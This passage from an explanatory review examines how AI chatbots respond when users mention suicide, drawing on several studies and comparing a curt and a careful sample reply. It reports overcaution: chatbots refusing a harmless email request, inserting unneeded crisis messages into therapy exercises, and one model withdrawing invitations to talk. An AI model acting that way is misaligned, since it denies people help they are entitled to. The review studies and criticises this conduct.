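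Gentler wording did not always help. One user preferred blunt refusals because she could recognise them. When the chatbot redirected her in its usual friendly voice, she found it harder to tell what was happening and trusted that voice less. This is an argument for putting the safety message in a visibly separate crisis banner while the conversation continues.

The man who had felt he was losing a friend later decided that ChatGPT was right to tell him to seek help, and he wished he had listened sooner. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. Another user accepted that the refusal was only a precaution but still felt that nobody could help. A survey taken immediately after a refusal would have missed the first man's change of mind, so early distress is a poor measure of whether the message helped.

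The professionals generally supported referring people to human care, even though they saw that it might hurt. One said that offering only a crisis number could make people feel the AI was hanging up on them. Another still thought a referral was the best default, because nobody can predict how a user will interpret any other reply.

### What people did after a crisis conversation

The survey by Ajmani and colleagues had more hopeful results. Each of the 53 adults wrote about one memorable crisis in which they had turned to a chatbot, and 79% were satisfied with the conversation. Afterwards, 22% tried a coping technique that the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. Another 16% went to sleep, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the immediate danger had eased.

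In the study by Ajmani and colleagues, no respondent reported contacting a crisis line, even when the chatbot had recommended one repeatedly. One was frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep without calling. The researchers write that some respondents found such referrals frustrating and dismissive, but they describe only this case. It shows that repeated advice can annoy someone without persuading them, but not how often that happens.

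The absence of calls is also weaker evidence against crisis line referrals than it seems. Only four respondents said they had turned to the chatbot while actively suicidal. Most were upset about a relationship, a worsening mental health condition or life in general, and for many of them a friend or therapist may have been a better choice than a crisis line. The paper doesn't report how many respondents received a referral. It also has no comparison group of people who had not used a chatbot, so some of the 38% who turned to a professional or a peer might have done so anyway.

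Ajmani and colleagues explain the results with a model from psychology in which people first contemplate a change, then prepare for it, then act. By this account, users who are given only a phone number are expected to act while they are still contemplating. After interviewing six clinicians and ten mental health advocates, the researchers recommend "bridge conversations", in which the chatbot helps the user choose one person to contact and work out what to say. They add that this may be unsuitable when someone needs emergency help immediately.

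### A model that stopped inviting users to talk

A chatbot can also withdraw without refusing anything. In the study of OLMo-2-32b mentioned earlier, Judd and colleagues had 43 clinicians and trainees play fictional clients in seven-message conversations. Each message revealed one more risk factor, such as hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt. The clinicians then recorded what each of the model's 829 replies contained.

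The model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek some kind of support, but only 14% of its replies invited the client to say more. When the client disclosed past self-harm, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% in the first reply to 0.8% in the seventh, while the model became more likely to acknowledge the risk. A user might well take that combination as a polite dismissal.

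The experiment cannot show that the disclosures caused the withdrawal. Every message added a risk factor, so the conversation grew longer and more serious at the same time, and there were no harmless conversations for comparison. The model may invite less discussion as any chat goes on. The clinicians also judged only the text, so the study doesn't show how a suicidal person would react. The Claude models in the refusal audit behaved differently and usually kept asking about safety.

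### Crisis messages during therapy exercises

Some therapies deliberately make people uncomfortable, and a crisis message can interfere with the treatment. In prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress, the patient describes a frightening memory in detail and stays with the distress until it becomes bearable. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) gave four AI models 250 moments from synthetic sessions of this kind, and three other models judged the replies.

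The judges flagged 274 cases of a model mentioning crisis lines or emergency services inappropriately. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite accounted for 139 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for two. When one simulated patient described a past car crash, Gemini told them to contact emergency services or a crisis line if they could not keep themselves safe. More than a third of the replies from Sonnet, Gemini and Qwen 3.5 contained the phrase "you are safe". The phrase would comfort most people, but this therapy is meant to teach patients that they can bear the distress without reassurance.

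The evidence is weaker for the study's most dramatic result, that the models' scores fell sharply in scenarios classed as "imminent risk". There were only six of these scenarios, and the paper gives two different scores for Sonnet on them (0.72 and 0.33). At least one of the six was a patient remembering a hostage situation, although the category was meant for acute suicidal ideation or self-harm. The AI that sorted the scenarios seems to have mistaken a memory for a present emergency, which is one of the errors Suhas BN and colleagues criticise in chatbots. The judges also often disagreed about whether a reply was therapeutically appropriate. Despite the paper's title, the researchers did not compare models with and without safety training, so they cannot show that the training caused the failures.

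In a second experiment, the models had to help a client replace an unhelpful thought with a more balanced one. In 29 versions, the researchers added a line about distress, such as thoughts of self-harm. The judges flagged Sonnet for inserting safety content in 31% of these. It typically acknowledged the disclosure, completed the exercise and then checked on the client's safety. The researchers counted this as interference and praised Qwen and Gemini, which added no disclaimers or crisis resources. Yet the clinicians in the study by Bentley and colleagues faulted chatbots for not finding out whether users were safe. Finishing the exercise and then asking about safety seems a sensible compromise when someone has just mentioned hurting themselves.

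These results apply mainly to people who use a chatbot to practise therapy. Most users who mention suicide are not in the middle of a structured exercise that a crisis number would interrupt.

### Does asking about suicide put the idea in someone's head?

A 2014 review by Dazzi and colleagues, cited by Judd and colleagues, found that asking about suicide does not induce suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. This is reassuring for companies that might avoid direct questions for fear of making things worse. In the studies the review covers, people asked the questions, often as part of research or care. Nobody has shown that questions from a chatbot are equally safe, but there is no obvious reason why they would plant the idea if the same questions from a person don't. The larger difference is that a clinician can do much more than a chatbot when someone answers "yes".

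Trigger warnings tell people that upsetting material is coming, whereas a crisis message responds to something the user has already said. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings, Content Warnings, and Content Notes* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) found that warnings reliably made people more anxious before they saw the material, but did not change how they felt about the material itself and generally did not lead them to avoid it.

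This has little bearing on crisis banners, but it is relevant to notices that prepare users for one. A long opening explanation of what will happen if the user mentions suicide could make them uneasy without making the eventual message less distressing. Some users and professionals interviewed by Tang and colleagues wanted the chatbot to explain its limits at the start. One professional compared this to therapists telling new patients when they must break confidentiality. People are entitled to that information even if it makes them anxious, but a short notice would probably be enough.

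### Ni and Yang's stages

Ni and Yang propose replacing the abrupt refusal with a Compassionate Completion Standard. The chatbot first explains, before any crisis, that it is an AI with safety rules and that it will tell the user if they apply.

If the system later detects a risk, the chatbot continues the conversation at a slower pace. It first tells the user that their feelings make sense, then explains in plain language that a safety rule may limit the topic and asks how that feels to hear. It offers two to four options, such as a calming exercise, a message to someone the user trusts or a planned call to a crisis line, and asks what might make reaching out easier. It keeps a steady tone throughout that reflects how strongly the user feels.

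In the remaining steps, the chatbot says that the restriction comes from its design and is not the user's fault. It then plans the next step with the user and checks that the plan suits them. Finally, it sums up what the two have done and explains how the conversation can resume later.

Most of this is sensible, but the sequence is too slow for someone in danger. If each stage took one reply, the user would not see a crisis line until the fourth reply after the system detected the risk. If one user in ten left after each reply (an invented figure), 73% (0.9³) would still be there to see it. A single reply could cover several stages, and the first reply should include the crisis line.

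Some of the sample wording is also risky. One line includes the phrase "safe for both of us", which implies that the chatbot could be hurt. A lonely user might take that literally, and saying it to a minor could conflict with New York's new ban on suggesting that a chatbot has feelings. The closing invitation to come back and continue might encourage the reliance on chatbots that Ajmani and colleagues warn about.

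### How the Partnership on AI's guidance compares

The primer by Saltz and Leibowicz reports five behaviours that four licensed professionals defined for replies to someone in crisis: naming the risk, expressing concern, encouraging the person to seek help, giving a specific resource and inviting them to keep talking. It does not provide a script. When the professionals tested six models, few consistently offered practical support or kept the conversation open.

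Both frameworks begin with the user's feelings and try to keep the person talking. The five behaviours are quicker to carry out and require a specific resource, while Ni and Yang treat a crisis line as one option among several. Ni and Yang also include explaining limits, offering a choice of next steps and helping the user take one.

Neither list includes a direct question about suicide, which is surprising given the reassuring research. The crisis lines' "question, persuade, refer" routine starts with one. Of the five behaviours, the closest to a direct question is a statement that the user is thinking about hurting themselves. If the user only hinted at this, the statement could be wrong and feel like an accusation, whereas a question would let them correct the chatbot.

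Their primer also explains why sympathy alone is not enough. A good clinician accepts that the patient is in pain but gently questions a belief such as being a burden to everyone. A chatbot that only validates may end up agreeing with the user's hopelessness. A chatbot can instead say that exhaustion makes sense after a terrible month, without agreeing that nothing will improve.

### Two replies to the same message

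Suppose an American user tells a chatbot that they have slept badly since a break-up and that some nights they don't see the point of anything. They ask for help with an email to their manager about taking time off. A curt reply might be:

> I'm sorry you're feeling this way, but I can't help with that. If you are in crisis, please call 988.

The number is correct, but the reply refuses a harmless request, and the user cannot tell whether the email or the sadness was the problem. It also leaves them to decide whether a few bad nights count as a crisis. A more careful reply might be:

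> That sounds like an exhausting few weeks. When you say you don't see the point of anything, are you having thoughts of suicide? It's okay to say yes. I'm an AI, so I can't check on you or send anyone, but a person can do more. You can call or text 988 at any time, or message a friend who knows about the break-up. If it's hard to start the message, I can help with the first line. We can also write the email to your manager now.

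The opening refers to what the user wrote, so it is harder to mistake for a script. People with lived experience who advise Samaritans said that kind, validating phrases can help people calm down. The question comes next because the right response depends on the answer. If the user says yes, the chatbot should set the email aside, ask whether they are in immediate danger and put the crisis line first. If they say they are only tired, they have only had to answer one extra question.

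The sentence about limits describes what an AI cannot do without suggesting that the user broke a rule. Tang and colleagues interviewed a user who liked a Replika message apologising that the chatbot was still learning how to discuss a topic. That wording avoids blaming the user, but it is misleading if the company has permanently restricted the topic. An honest version would say that the chatbot has limits on this topic and that the user did nothing wrong by raising it.

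The reply then offers a choice between a crisis line and a friend, and between calling and texting. One of the professionals suggested asking people which of two crisis services they would be more likely to use, because choosing reminds them that they have some control. The choices have to be realistic. A disabled user told the researchers that advice to take a walk outside ignored her circumstances and could make her more distressed. Similarly, a chatbot should not suggest messaging a friend to someone who has just said they have none.

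Offering to write the first line leaves the user less to do next. The offer to continue with the email keeps the conversation open and may also be useful, since time off could relieve some of the pressure. The reply is fairly long for a distressed person, so a company might do better to ask the question first and save the offer of help with a message for the next reply. The crisis line should stay in the first reply because the user may not return.

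Tang and colleagues worry that laws such as California's SB 243 will push companies towards standard text that is easy to defend legally. But both replies contain a crisis referral, so a company can meet the requirement to include one without sounding like the first reply.

### Which advice has evidence behind it?

The table labels advice "tested" if researchers have measured its effect on people in any setting, "expert consensus" if clinical guidance broadly supports it, and "conjecture" if it rests on argument or on the preferences of a few people. No trial has evaluated any of the advice with suicidal chatbot users.

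| Advice | Status | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge what the user said first | Expert consensus | Sympathy can turn into agreement with hopeless beliefs |
| Ask directly about suicide | Tested in clinical settings | A chatbot can do less than a clinician if the answer is yes |
| Name a specific service | Expert consensus | The user may have tried it already or be afraid of it |
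| Explain limits without blame | Conjecture | A comforting explanation may be untrue |
| Offer two or more choices | Conjecture | Some options may be useless to this user |
| Help with the first step | Conjecture | It may delay emergency help |
| Stay in the conversation | Expert consensus | A longer conversation gives the chatbot more chances to say something harmful |

The risk in the last row is the most serious. Ni and Yang ask for randomised trials to test whether their gentler steps prolong dangerous conversations. A company could run one by randomly giving users either the curt reply or the careful one, with the same crisis line in both. It could then compare how many users in each group contacted somebody and how often the chatbot's later replies were unsafe.

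The trial should also measure whether people mention suicidal thoughts again, since lost trust is the harm that prompted the hypothesis. But someone may stop mentioning them because they feel better or because they have learned to hide them. To tell which, researchers would have to ask participants directly, preferably in a survey that the chatbot company does not run.
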